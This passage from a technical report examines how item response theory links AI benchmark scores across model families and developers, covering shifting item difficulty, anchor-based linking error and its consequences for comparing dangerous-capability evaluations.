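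So a second ability can produce a large shift for a particular model, but the broad division between STEM and other subjects explains little of the DIF between families. The share of items the audit flagged was only about 7 percentage points higher in STEM than elsewhere. Narrower abilities might explain more, although repeatable differences between families remained even in Zheng and Yang's statistical model, which already included several abilities.

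### Training on test items

A model that has seen an item and its answer in training may pass it regardless of ability, which makes the item look easier for that model's family. *From Static Benchmarks to Adaptive Testing* (2023) cites evidence that models do better on benchmarks published before their training data was created than on later ones. Exposure to the tests could explain this, but the later benchmarks may also be harder.

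Contaminated items are hard to identify. Zhou, Huang and colleagues treat a very high guessing rate, the chance that even a very weak model answers an item correctly, as a warning sign of contamination. But their pool included only four weak models, so an easy item that all four answered from general knowledge would be hard to distinguish from one they had memorised.

Rewriting the items is a more direct check, because a memorised answer should be of little use on a changed question. *RIDE* trained a model to rewrite mathematics competition problems. On 30 problems from a 2024 American competition, the rewriting reduced Llama 4 Scout's correct answers from 9 to 1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 27. A fall like Llama 4 Scout's is weak evidence of training on the test, because the rewritten problems were meant to be harder. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released before the competition took place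 and so could not have memorised its answers, also fell, from 8 to 1.

### Answer format, prompts and images

The way testers record answers can also shift results. Takayama and Shimizu compared two sets of MMLU results for the same 22 models. The Open LLM Leaderboard recorded the probability each model gave the correct option, while Stanford's HELM project recorded whether the model's generated answer was right. HELM's records tended to give higher ability estimates. A model that gives the correct option a 60% probability on every question scores 60% by the leaderboard's method and can score 100% by HELM's. When they converted the leaderboard's probabilities to right-or-wrong answers, average accuracy came much closer to HELM's.

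If the format affected every item equally, the difficulty order would not change. But the remaining differences varied in size and direction between models and subjects. The two projects also used different prompts and may have tested different versions of some models, so the comparison does not isolate any one cause.

Probabilities may also reflect differences in confidence. On high school government and politics questions, many models derived from Mistral's gave the correct answer a different average probability than other models with the same estimated ability did. The models could have differed in knowledge, or only in how they spread their probabilities.

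The set-up matters even more for AI agents. The Stanford AIMS Lab notes that performance depends as much on the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps, as on the model. If each developer uses its own scaffold, a task that a developer's scaffold handles badly will look hard for that developer's models. Testing every model with the same scaffold would remove the differences between scaffolds, though the shared scaffold may suit some families better than others.

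Image input may have a similar effect, as with Zeinfeld and colleagues' chemistry diagrams and the physics graphs that GPT-5 apparently misread. Neither study compared model families on this point.

### Wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key penalises models that know the correct answer. Suppose strong models choose the correct option on a four-option item 91% of the time and divide the rest evenly among the other three. They match the wrong key only 3% of the time, while weak models that guess match it 25% of the time, so the item looks much harder for the stronger family. It would look easy for a family that had memorised the published key.

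Paquin and Jain matched 5,984 MMLU items to an earlier re-annotation, which had flagged 374 of them as erroneous. The flagged items had an average difficulty of 1.86, compared with −0.10 for the rest, a gap almost as large as the standard deviation across the whole test (2.24). Because Paquin and Jain estimated these difficulties from all families together, the figures do not measure how much the errors shift difficulty between families.

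### What would remove each shift

| Cause | Model with several abilities | Cleaning or changing the items | More data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few models, or many copies | No | No | Yes, if the added models are independent |
| Nearly all models pass or fail | No | Yes, by dropping those items | Yes, if the added models are weak or strong enough to give mixed results |
| Guessing | No, but a guessing floor in the model helps | Yes, by asking for open answers | No |
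| A second ability | Yes, if enough items measure it | Only by narrowing what the test covers | No |
| Training on test items | Rarely, because exposure varies item by item | Yes, if testers can identify the items | No, though it can help identify them |
| Different formats, prompts or scaffolds | Not reliably, if each family has its own | Partly, by using the same set-up for all | No |
| Image input | Yes, if enough items use images | Yes, with equivalent text versions | No |
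| Wrong answer keys | No | Yes | No, though it can help find them |

A model with several abilities complicates linking because it replaces one scale with several. In the chemistry example, it would correctly show that families X and Y are equal in chemistry and two logits apart in diagram reading. The analyst would still have to decide how much diagram reading should count before saying which family is more capable overall.

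## What shifting difficulty does to a link through shared items

Some differences in difficulty will remain after analysts have fixed everything they can in the items and the statistical model. How much these differences distort a link depends on their size, but even more on whether they are in the same direction.

### How shared items carry a scale

*IRT Equating using mirt*, a tutorial on linking, describes three methods. Separate calibration estimates item difficulties for each test on its own, then uses the shared items to convert one scale into the other. Anchored calibration estimates difficulties for the first test, then fixes the shared items at those values while analysing the second. Concurrent calibration analyses both tests together. All three methods assume that a shared item is equally hard for both sets of test-takers once the difficulties are on a common scale.

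Separate calibration under the Rasch model shows most clearly what happens when that assumption fails. Suppose two developers each calibrate a test on their own models, and anchor item i has difficulty b_i for the first developer's family. The zero of a Rasch scale is arbitrary, so the second developer's numbers all differ from the first's by some constant c. The anchor is also harder for the second family by d_i, so the second developer estimates its difficulty as b_i + d_i + c. To find c, the analyst subtracts the anchors' average difficulty on the first scale from their average on the second:

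estimated c = average(b_i + d_i + c) − average(b_i) = c + average(d_i)

A model from the second family with a true ability of θ has an ability of θ + c on its own developer's scale. Subtracting the estimated c moves it to the first scale:

θ + c − (c + average(d_i)) = θ − average(d_i)

The link therefore places the model too low if the anchors are harder for its family and too high if they are easier, by the anchors' average shift in difficulty. This error is the same for every model in the second family, so it distorts comparisons across families but not within the family.

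Anchored calibration gives nearly the same result, except that it weights each anchor by roughly p × (1 − p), where p is the model's chance of passing it. A shift on an item that the model passes half the time therefore counts almost three times as much as a shift on one it passes 90% of the time.

### Shifts that average out and shifts that don't

Suppose the shifts are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of s logits. Their average over k anchors then has a standard deviation of s/√k. If s is 1 logit, the typical error in the link is 0.22 logits with 20 anchors and 0.45 logits with five. Near a pass rate of 50%, that is an error of 5 to 6 percentage points with 20 anchors and about 11 with five.

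Independence is a generous assumption. If the anchors are all web-hacking tasks that need the same browser tool, a family that handles the tool badly will find every one of them harder. When each pair of shifts correlates at r, the typical error is

s × √(r + (1 − r)/k)

The part under the root that contains r alone does not shrink as anchors are added.

| Anchors | Typical error, independent shifts | Typical error, shifts correlated at 0.2 |
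|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 logits (11 points) | 0.60 logits (15 points) |
| 10 | 0.32 logits (8 points) | 0.53 logits (13 points) |
| 20 | 0.22 logits (6 points) | 0.49 logits (12 points) |
| 100 | 0.10 logits (2 points) | 0.46 logits (11 points) |

If the anchors' difficulty shifts have a correlation of only 0.2, a hundred anchors estimate the link no more precisely than five independent ones. In the extreme case, every anchor shifts by the same amount, and adding anchors does not reduce the error. A shared shift of 0.5 logits changes a predicted success rate near 50% by about 12 percentage points.

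The spread of 1 logit is a round number, and Dhar and colleagues found larger shifts between languages. Paquin and Jain's results for model families on MMLU suggest smaller shifts, with a spread of perhaps 0.4 to 0.6 logits if they follow a bell curve. That spread would roughly halve the errors in the table.

Even so, ten shared tasks may be too few to rank two developers' models that score 60% and 45% on separate tests. If the tests are equally hard, the gap between the models is 0.61 logits. If the difficulties of the shared tasks shift independently with a standard deviation of 1 logit, the link has a 95% margin of error of about 0.62 logits, enough to erase the gap. With a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the margin falls to 0.31, so the order of the models is reasonably safe but the size of the gap is still uncertain.

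Testing the same models again on the same anchors will not reduce the linking error, because that error comes from the choice of anchors. Repeated runs do reduce the noise in a model's estimated ability. After one attempt at each of 20 items of middling difficulty, that noise is about 0.45 logits, twice the linking error for 20 anchors with independent shifts.

### A scrambled order with a correct link, and the reverse

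Only the average shift in anchor difficulty affects a Rasch link, so the order of the anchors can be a poor guide to the link's accuracy. In this invented example, four anchors link one model family to another under two patterns of shifts.

| Anchor | Difficulty for family 1 | Difficulty for family 2, cancelling shifts | Difficulty for family 2, equal shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
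| B | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| D | 1.5 | −1.5 | 2.0 |
| Rank correlation with family 1 | | −1 | 1 |
| Error of the link | | 0 | 0.5 logits |

When the shifts cancel, the order of item difficulty in family 2 is exactly reversed, yet the link is perfect. When the shifts are equal, the two orders match, but the link puts every model in family 2 half a logit too low. The rank correlation between two families' difficulties therefore isn't enough to tell whether a link is accurate.

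A scrambled order still means that the link depends heavily on which anchors are in it. If the analyst drops anchor A, the remaining shifts average −1 logit and the link is wrong by that much, whereas dropping an anchor from the equal-shift set does not change the link. An analyst who finds a scrambled order therefore needs many anchors.

Shifts that cancel on average can also distort the unit of the scale, even when they leave its zero in the right place. Suppose every anchor has a difficulty of 0 for family 1, while for family 2 half are 1 logit harder and half are 1 logit easier. A family 2 model with an ability of 1 passes 50% of the harder anchors and 88% of the easier ones, or 69% overall. Anchored calibration treats all the anchors as having a difficulty of 0, so it estimates the model's ability as 0.8. It underestimates the ability of strong family 2 models in this way and, by the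 same reasoning, overestimates that of weak ones.

The two-parameter model adds a risk because the analyst has to estimate the unit of the second scale as well as its zero. The mean–sigma method does this by matching the mean and standard deviation of the anchors' difficulties across the two families. Independent shifts increase the standard deviation for the second family. If the anchors' difficulties have a standard deviation of 1.4 logits for the first family and the shifts have a standard deviation of 1 logit, the standard deviation for the second family is about 1.7 logits. The method treats this increase as a difference in units and shrinks the second scale by about 19%. A model from that family that is 2 logits above the average anchor is then placed only 1.6 logits above it.

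### Why the anchors cannot reveal a shared shift

Under the Rasch model, a family's chance of passing an anchor depends on θ − b_i − d_i. If every d_i is 0.5, the chances are the same as for a family with ability θ − 0.5 and no shift, so no amount of anchor data can distinguish the two explanations.

In the five-item example from Wallin and Huang, a badly chosen anchor overstated the second group's ability by 0.8 logits. Other rules fit the responses equally well. One common rule requires the shifts to sum to zero, which here overstates the group's ability by 0.28 logits, the average of the five shifts. Another minimizes the sum of the absolute shifts, which amounts to assuming that the median shift is zero. It recovers the group's true ability here because three of the five items have no shift. According to the review, the response data alone justify neither rule.

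In that example, the rules at least give different estimates, so the analyst can see that something is wrong. If all five items were 0.5 logits harder for the second group, using any single item as the anchor, the average or the median would give the same estimate, which would be 0.5 logits too low.

A link through a single anchor item is the most vulnerable to shifting difficulty, because the anchor's entire shift becomes error in the link. *Rating the Raters* (2026) used such a link to compare how language models and people rate comments for hatefulness. It aligned the two scales on an item about a comment's sentiment, then found that two other items, on hate speech and dehumanisation, ranked differently for models and people. The choice of anchor does not affect the distances between items within each scale, but it does affect how far each item appears to shift between models and people,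 because that shift is measured relative to the sentiment item.

*Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) shows the same effect in a real 13-item exam, which two groups of students took in back-to-back sessions. With item 1 as the anchor, almost every other item seemed to differ in difficulty between the groups. Switching the anchor to item 10 shifted all the differences by the same amount, leaving their pattern unchanged. A data-driven rule selected yet another anchor, item 12.

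Using several anchors lets the analyst detect uneven shifts in difficulty. A single change in ability cannot explain them all, so a model that forces every anchor to be equally hard for both groups will fit badly. Analysts often respond with purification: they remove the anchors that stand out, estimate the link again and repeat until the set stops changing. Zheng and Yang ran three such rounds to choose their more stable items.

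Purification works if most of the anchors are sound. Suppose 12 of 20 anchors are 0.8 logits harder for the second family and the other eight have not shifted. The first link is off by the average shift, 0.48 logits. Measured against that link, the 12 shifted anchors look 0.32 logits too hard, which is below the Educational Testing Service's threshold for a moderate shift (0.43). The eight sound anchors look 0.48 logits too easy, which is above it. The analyst therefore removes the sound anchors, and the error grows to 0.8 logits. The remaining 12 anchors agree perfectly with one another, but Wallin and Huang warn that a stable set of anchors is not necessarily invariant.

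Item-by-item thresholds have a related weakness, since small shifts in the same direction can distort the link more than large shifts that cancel. If 20 anchors were each 0.3 logits harder for the second family, even an analyst who knew the true shifts would count each one as negligible, yet the link would be off by 0.3 logits, or about 7 percentage points. A single anchor with a shift of 2 logits would look alarming, but among 20 anchors it moves the link by only 0.1 logits.

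Reporting uncertainty does not necessarily account for the problem either. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) describes a careful way to carry linking error into later results. The method draws many plausible sets of item properties, computes a separate link for each set, and applies that link to all the items in that set. The spread of the results then includes the uncertainty of the link. But a shift common to all anchors moves every link by the same amount, so it leaves their spread unchanged.

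Detecting a shared shift requires evidence from tasks other than the anchors, because the shift is an error only if the anchors are unrepresentative of the other tasks that the scale is supposed to cover. If every hacking task were half a logit harder for one family, that family would be worse at hacking, and the link would be right. To check whether the anchors are representative, an analyst can give the second family's models some of the first developer's remaining tasks. If the models do better on these than the link predicts, the anchors were unusually hard for them. The added tasks then become shared items too, and it remains unknown whether the larger set represents the tasks that the second family has still not tried.

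Sometimes there are no sound anchors. *Accounting for Measurement Bias* (2025), on rankings of countries by school assessments, argues that every item may be unusually hard or easy for some country, and that analysts could hardly identify an exception in advance. Instead of fixed anchors, it requires only that each item work normally in some baseline set of countries, which can differ from item to item. The same idea could apply to several model families, since an item that is unusually hard or easy for Llama models might still connect Qwen to Gemini. With only two families, there is no third to compare them with to tell which one is unusual.

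### An experiment with fixed anchors

Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, tested anchored calibration on a large scale as a way to add new datasets to a collection of tests without rerunning every old model. They first fitted a two-parameter model with several abilities to one dataset, using the answers of a pool of reference models. They then grouped items with similar properties and kept the most representative item of each group as an anchor. For each new dataset, they estimated the items' parameters while holding all earlier anchors fixed, and chose new anchors in the same way. A new model then had to answer only the anchors, and the method used those answers to predict its score on the full datasets.

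One collection had six well-known datasets with results for 395 models, and the other had the 57 subjects of MMLU with results for 428 models. With 100 anchors per dataset, the predictions were off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average, and the error did not build up as the collection grew. The predicted and actual rankings of models agreed closely.

| Collection | Anchors per dataset | Random items | Concurrent calibration | Anchored calibration |
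|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six datasets | 25 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Six datasets | 100 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Six datasets | 200 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| MMLU subjects | 10 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| MMLU subjects | 25 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| MMLU subjects | 50 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| MMLU subjects | 100 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The figures are Spearman correlations. Anchored calibration matched concurrent calibration almost exactly, so holding old difficulties fixed made little difference. But plain accuracy on random items, which uses no difficulty estimates, came within 0.03 of the anchored method once there were 100 items from each of the six datasets, and was as good or slightly better on MMLU from 25 items up. The correlation for MMLU reached 0.98 because its smallest subjects contain only 100 questions, so 100 anchors are the entire test. A score estimated from 100 random items on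 a long test with a 70% pass rate would differ from the full score by about 3.7 points on average, compared with the 2 to 3 points that Habba and colleagues report.

Their task was also easier than linking two developers' tests. The method predicted a model's score on a dataset from its answers to 100 items in that dataset, along with the anchors from earlier datasets. An analyst with two developers' results has to predict a model's score on a test from which it has answered perhaps five or ten items.

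The result may not apply across developers, because the reference models and the test models came from the same two collections. The reported conditions vary the order of the datasets, the number of anchors and the size of the reference pool, but none tests a model family that is missing from the pool. When a family appears among both the reference and test models, the reference difficulties already partly reflect any shift that affects it. The errors of 2 to 3 points are therefore best read as the method's accuracy for new models that resemble the reference models. A fixed subset can do much worse on unfamiliar families, as it did on TruthfulQA in the study by Balkır and colleagues.

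On the six datasets, predictions were unstable with 25 reference models and became reliable at around 100, while on MMLU 25 were enough. A developer that calibrates only on its own distinct models will usually have far fewer than 100. Errors also rose substantially when Habba and colleagues chose the most discriminating items as anchors instead of representative ones, because the discriminating items were bunched in a narrow part of the range.

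In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) held out a group of related models. They calibrated ARC, a set of school science questions, on 3,296 models, then tested 321 models based on Mistral's Mixtral. An adaptive test predicted the Mixtral models' full scores with an average error of about 4.4 percentage points, compared with 3.3 when the researchers held out models at random. The error was also about 4.4 points for models released after those in the calibration set. This modest increase is good evidence that difficulties estimated on other models remain useful for unfamiliar ones.

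It is not quite a test of an unseen developer, because Mistral's other models, close relatives of Mixtral, presumably stayed in the calibration set. Li and colleagues also report that errors in estimated ability barely changed for the Mixtral models, and fell in two of three settings. They measure error by comparing the ability estimated from a short test with the ability estimated from the full set of items, using the same borrowed difficulties for both. A shift that affects all the items equally would move both estimates together, so this measure would not detect it.

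### Linking through shared models

Analysts can also link two tests by giving both to some of the same models, rather than giving some of the same items to two groups of models. Li and colleagues did this to make their calibration manageable. They split each benchmark into subsets of at least 100 items, estimated the properties of each subset separately, and then aligned the subsets so that the models had the same average ability and the same spread on all of them. For HellaSwag, the same 3,467 models took all 50 subsets, which contained 5,600 items in total, a complete overlap that is rare in human testing.

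The method replaces the assumption about items with one about models. Suppose shared model m has an ability of θ_m on the first test and θ_m + e_m on the second, where e_m is its particular strength at whatever the second test measures. If e_m is positive on average across the shared models, the analyst concludes that the second test is easier than it is and underestimates every model that took it. The error is the average of e_m. The tests need no items in common, but the shared models' average e_m must equal that of the models being compared.

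Li and colleagues could rely on this because their subsets were parts of one benchmark. Two developers' hacking tests might differ more. If the first consists of short puzzles and the second of day-long intrusions, and all the shared models are small open-weight ones that lose track of long tasks, e_m will be negative for all of them. The second test will look harder than it is for large models, so the link will overstate the ability of the second developer's models. Adding more small models will not correct this, just as adding more anchors does not correct a shared shift.

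Shared models have one clear advantage over a handful of shared items, because shifts in individual items' difficulty average out over each whole test. With 200 items per test and independent shifts of 1 logit, the shifts contribute an error of only about 0.07 logits per test, compared with 0.45 for a link through five shared items. However, the shared models must be the same in both tests, with the same version, scaffold and limits on time and computation.

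Public results satisfy these conditions only in part. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) collected 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, and fitted one curve per benchmark to put all the configurations on a single ability scale. The scores cover only 10.3% of the possible combinations of configuration and benchmark. If the gaps were random, an average pair of benchmarks would have fewer than four configurations in common, so many of the links must run through chains of other benchmarks, with a possible error at each step.

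The resulting scale was still informative. When Lin and Lin withheld whole groups of related benchmarks, the scale's ranking of models had an average correlation of 0.80 with the withheld rankings across 120 benchmarks. Using all the available benchmarks gave better predictions than using a curated set of ten, which reached 0.77 on the same models. These figures concern rankings, not distances on the scale. Developers also choose which results to publish. If they tend to report the benchmarks that suit their models, e_m is positive wherever a score exists, and the scale cannot correct for the missing scores. In 38 of the benchmarks, the reported scores also came from conflicting test procedures.

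### How many shared models a link needs

A Rasch link needs one number, the constant that separates the two scales. If their units may also differ, the link needs a slope too, which is hard to estimate from a few shared models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined two such links in an audit of public evidence on AI progress.

One link connects two versions of the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes with 50% probability. Seven systems in Costa's record have results on both version 1.0 and version 1.1. On a logarithmic scale, the slope from the old version to the new was 1.21, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor.

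Over a long range, even a slope slightly different from 1 has a large effect. If two systems' horizons differ by five doublings, or a factor of 32, on the old version, a slope of 1.21 means they differ by a factor of about 65 on the new one. The ends of the slope's confidence interval give factors of about 34 and 124. Leaving out one system at a time gave slopes between 1.13 and 1.28. Costa's method treats the old results as exact, but noise in them would flatten the fitted line, so the true slope may be steeper.

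The second link connects MMLU to its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, through six systems. The slope was 0.98 on the logit scale, which looks like a simple change of difficulty, but it was 1.31 with raw percentages and 1.98 with logarithms of the percentages. So whether the new test widens the differences between models depends on the scale the analyst chooses. MMLU-Pro also changed the questions and the number of answer options, and Costa presents the comparison as a stress test, not as a proper link between equivalent tests.

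With so few systems, only a large distortion could be detected. Each link had an 80% chance of detecting a slope that departs from 1 by about 25%. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure with the same reliability would take 31 shared systems for the METR link and 23 for the MMLU link, assuming the same noise and the same spread of scores. If the slope is off by 10%, a system five doublings from the centre of the link is misplaced by half a doubling, or a factor of 1.4.

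Doubling the spread of the shared systems' old scores would halve the uncertainty of the slope, as would quadrupling the number of systems. Costa recommends choosing shared systems or items deliberately, across the whole range of earlier scores and across model families. Including a variety of families makes it less likely that the shared systems all depart from the others in the same direction.

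## What this means for comparing hazard results

Most of the evidence so far comes from tests of general ability, whereas hazard results come from tests of dangerous capabilities or harmful behaviour. Item-level data on hazard tests are scarce, and the largest collection covers harmful behaviour.

### Safety benchmarks

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested up to 192 chat models on 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks contain harmful requests and count a refusal as a pass. One, OR-Bench-Hard, contains harmless requests that look harmful, and counts a refusal as a failure.

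The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then looked for underlying traits in the 134 models with complete data. One trait explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. They labelled the three traits "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm". Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two sets of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89 with each other and at about −0.7 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful. If anchors mixed harmful and harmless requests, their results would therefore partly cancel out.

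The third trait is less certain because it rests on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two benchmarks that the study scored by matching text. The scoring method may have produced some of their correlation. The researchers consider it firmly established only that there are "at least two" traits.

Those 134 models form 8,911 pairs. In 41 of the pairs, the two models were so close in ability that a 40-item test could not distinguish them on any benchmark, yet their results differed on a median of 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total. This is weaker evidence of unstable difficulty than it seems, because two models that each have a chance p of passing an item will differ on it with probability 2 × p × (1 − p), which is 21% when p is 88%. Ordinary noise also contributes. When the researchers repeated items on the same models, a median of 2.8% of results changed on one benchmark and 25% on another.

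A link between developers depends on whether models from the same developer tend to fail the same items, and whether those items differ from the ones another developer's models fail. The study did not test this. Its pool includes 36 of Alibaba's Qwen models and 17 OpenAI models, enough to estimate the typical size of shifts between those families, but the difference in difficulty for any single item would have a standard error of at least 0.59 logits. In a post about the work, also called *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the researchers say future models will need their own calibration.

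In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) analysed six safety benchmarks. They similarly warn that item parameters describe the group of models tested and are not intrinsic properties of the items. Five of the benchmarks concern safe behaviour, while the sixth, WMDP-Bio, is the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that test knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

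### Tests of dangerous knowledge and skill

Spagliardi and colleagues gave the 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions to 29 models and counted a correct answer as unsafe. On their scale, an item is "difficult" when most models answer it correctly, and a model with no biology knowledge ranks among the safest. An analyst would have to reverse this scale before linking it to a developer's biology test.

They also tested whether item properties carried over to new models, by calibrating on 19 models and ranking the other 10. A 78-item adaptive test produced a ranking that correlated at 0.90 with the full-test ranking, compared with 0.86 for 78 random items, so using the item properties helped only a little. The researchers chose the 10 models at random, so the calibration set probably included models from the same families as many of them.

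WMDP measures danger only indirectly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses WMDP's 408 chemistry questions and notes that they cover background knowledge, not the ability to develop or deploy a weapon. It also notes that they exclude anything too sensitive to publish, so the most dangerous items were deliberately left out of the public data.

In cybersecurity, *CWE-bench* (2026) applies a Rasch model to 250 tasks that test defence rather than attack. Each AI agent attempted every task four times. The Rasch model predicts that the strongest agent would solve 66 tasks less than half the time, with a 95% interval of 48 to 78. Like the analysis of WMDP-Bio, the model gives each task a single difficulty for all test-takers, so it cannot reveal differential item functioning (DIF) between model families.

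### How the US government uses IRT

The US government already uses IRT to compare models from different developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), fits a Rasch model to results from tests it runs itself. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which evaluates a Chinese company's model, used 15 benchmarks to place 35 models on a scale of overall capability, and had a separate scale for hacking. On both scales, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so one logit is about 174 points.

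CAISI avoids much of the linking problem by giving many of the same tasks to models from different developers, with the same scaffold and a fixed budget for each test. It also commits to its benchmarks before seeing the results. This mattered when CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the model matched American models released about two months earlier, but on CAISI's it matched one released about eight months earlier.

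Some of the set-up still has to suit the model. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it. The model averaged about 97% with the prompt, and a five-point drop from there is about one logit, so a generic prompt would have made the mathematics items look much harder for this model.

The same tasks can be harder for one model family than for another. CAISI's published descriptions of its method mention no test for DIF, and its July 2026 hacking results suggest that one would be useful.

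| Test | Anthropic's Mythos Preview | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacking a browser's JavaScript engine) | 57.2% | 40.7% |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 65.6% | 70.5% |

Under the Rasch model, the more capable model should lead on both tests. If the ExploitBench gap of about 0.67 logits also held on CTF-Archive, Mythos Preview would have scored about 82% there. That is 17 points above its actual score, a difference of more than four standard errors. The calculation is rough because ExploitBench gives partial credit and the two tests had different budgets. Still, an analyst who linked the two developers' results through exploit-building tasks would conclude that Anthropic's model was better at hacking, while one who used CTF-Archive's puzzles would find the models about equal or OpenAI's slightly ahead.

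CAISI also uses IRT to fill gaps in its data. It scored DeepSeek V4 on only some of the 285 CTF-Archive tasks and estimated that it would score 32% on the full set. That estimate assumes the relative difficulty of the tasks is the same for DeepSeek V4 as for the other models.

In February 2026, NIST published AI 800-3, a report on statistical models for AI evaluation. The announcement, NIST's *New Report*, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a test's questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is less certain because a test contains only a sample of that population. Anchor items are likewise a sample of the tasks that could have linked two tests.

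AI 800-3 demonstrates generalised linear mixed models, which can estimate both the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question. It applies them to 22 AI models and three public tests of general ability. An evaluator could add a term for each combination of question and model family. The spread of those terms would show how far difficulty typically shifts between families, which an analyst needs to know to calculate the error of a link.

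### Refusals that look like difficulty

A model can fail a hazard test because it cannot do a task or because it refuses to try. If an evaluator records both as failures, refused tasks look difficult. Suppose two models would each pass 80% of a set of equally hard anchor tasks if they tried them all, but the second refuses 30% of them. Its pass rate drops to 56%, and a Rasch analysis places it 1.1 logits below the first. The error makes the second model look less dangerous than it is, because a user who gets around the refusals can use its full ability.

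Refusals also depend on how a task is worded. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests with a clearly malicious purpose but did not refuse any of ten exploit-building tasks. If one developer states the harmful aim in its tasks and another doesn't, the first developer's tasks will look harder for any model that refuses more often when the aim is stated.

For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models without system-level safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests. The models still had any tendency to refuse that they had learned in training. That tendency seems to matter little on multiple-choice questions. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) records that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of WMDP's biology questions and 1.7% of its chemistry questions, while three other models refused none. Even if gpt-oss-120b had answered every refused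 chemistry question correctly, its score of 73.3% would have risen by only 1.7 points. Refusals may matter more on long agentic tasks, which give a model many more opportunities to stop.

Evaluators can record refusals separately and treat them as missing results. This works if a model refuses tasks because of their wording. If it mostly refuses tasks it would have failed, leaving those tasks out overstates its capability.

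### Few items, secret items and few models

Hazard tests are often small. ExploitBench covers 41 software vulnerabilities, and CAISI's set of malicious hacking requests contains 30. If two developers shared a quarter of a 40-task test, the link between their results would depend on ten anchor tasks.

Secrecy makes developers' tests less likely to overlap. Testers keep items private to stop models from training on them, and because some items would be dangerous to publish. Developers who can't see each other's tests will have tasks in common only if they arrange it or draw on the same public source.

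Few evaluators can test the strongest models without safeguards, and open-weight models, which anyone can run, are often missing from the most informative tests. In Costa's record of 62 AI systems, all 26 with a time horizon from METR are closed. None of the 35 open-weight systems has one, so they can't currently serve as shared models for linking METR's measure to another test.

### Thresholds stated in terms of human skill

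Developers often define dangerous capability relative to people, for example by asking whether a model could help a novice do something that normally requires an expert. An IRT scale does not provide this human reference point, as *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on using models' results to predict how long tasks take people, also notes. Someone has to label the tasks by human difficulty, and those labels may not match the tasks' difficulty for models.

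NIST's analysis includes GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions whose writers labelled questions as hard for undergraduates, hard for graduate students or expert-level. The three groups had almost the same median difficulty for the 22 models. NIST notes that the labels may also be wrong about human difficulty.

The time people need for a task seems to be a better guide. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. Tasks that took people longer were generally harder for the AI systems, but difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A small gain in ability can therefore raise a system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes, while moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger gain. If a developer set a threshold at 15 minutes, a small linking error could put a system on the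 wrong side of it.

### A worked example at a 50% threshold

Suppose one developer treats a 50% pass rate on its hacking test as a warning sign. An analyst wants to know whether another developer's model, which has not taken the test, would reach that level. The two developers' tests share five anchors, whose difficulties shift independently between the model families with a standard deviation of 1 logit. The typical error of such a link is 0.45 logits, as the previous section showed.

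If the model's true pass rate is exactly 50%, an error of that size makes it read as

1 / (1 + exp(0.45)) = 39%

or, in the other direction, 61%. The 95% range is wider, from 29% to 71%. If the analyst estimated the model's ability from a single attempt at each of 20 tasks, the noise in that estimate widens the range to between 22% and 78%.

If a model's true pass rate were 60%, linking error alone would put its estimated pass rate below the 50% threshold 18% of the time. To be 95% confident that a model's true pass rate is below 50%, the analyst would need an estimate of about 32% or less. These figures assume that the shifts in difficulty average zero, so they do not include the effect of a shift common to all the anchors.

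*HiBayES* (2025) raises a similar concern about ordinary test scores. An accuracy figure without a margin of error doesn't show whether a model has really reached a threshold. Linking adds error that the usual margin for a test score doesn't include.

### Options for comparing developers

Linking through shared tasks and reporting the added uncertainty works best when the tests share at least 20 varied tasks and the gap between the models is large. In the threshold example, 20 shared tasks would narrow the 95% range due to linking error to between 39% and 61%. The analyst needs both developers' results on each shared task and an estimate of how widely task difficulty shifts between model families. For now, that estimate would have to come from general tests. Paquin and Jain's MMLU results, for example, suggest a spread of 0.4 to 0.6 logits. The shifts may be larger on hazard tests.

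Screening the anchors for DIF first is most useful when a few of them are faulty for reasons that a reviewer can confirm, such as a broken tool or wording that triggers refusals in one family. To confirm these reasons, reviewers need access to the items as well as the results. Screening for differences between whole families also takes at least 78 distinct models per family for a large shift of 0.64 logits on one item to be twice its standard error.

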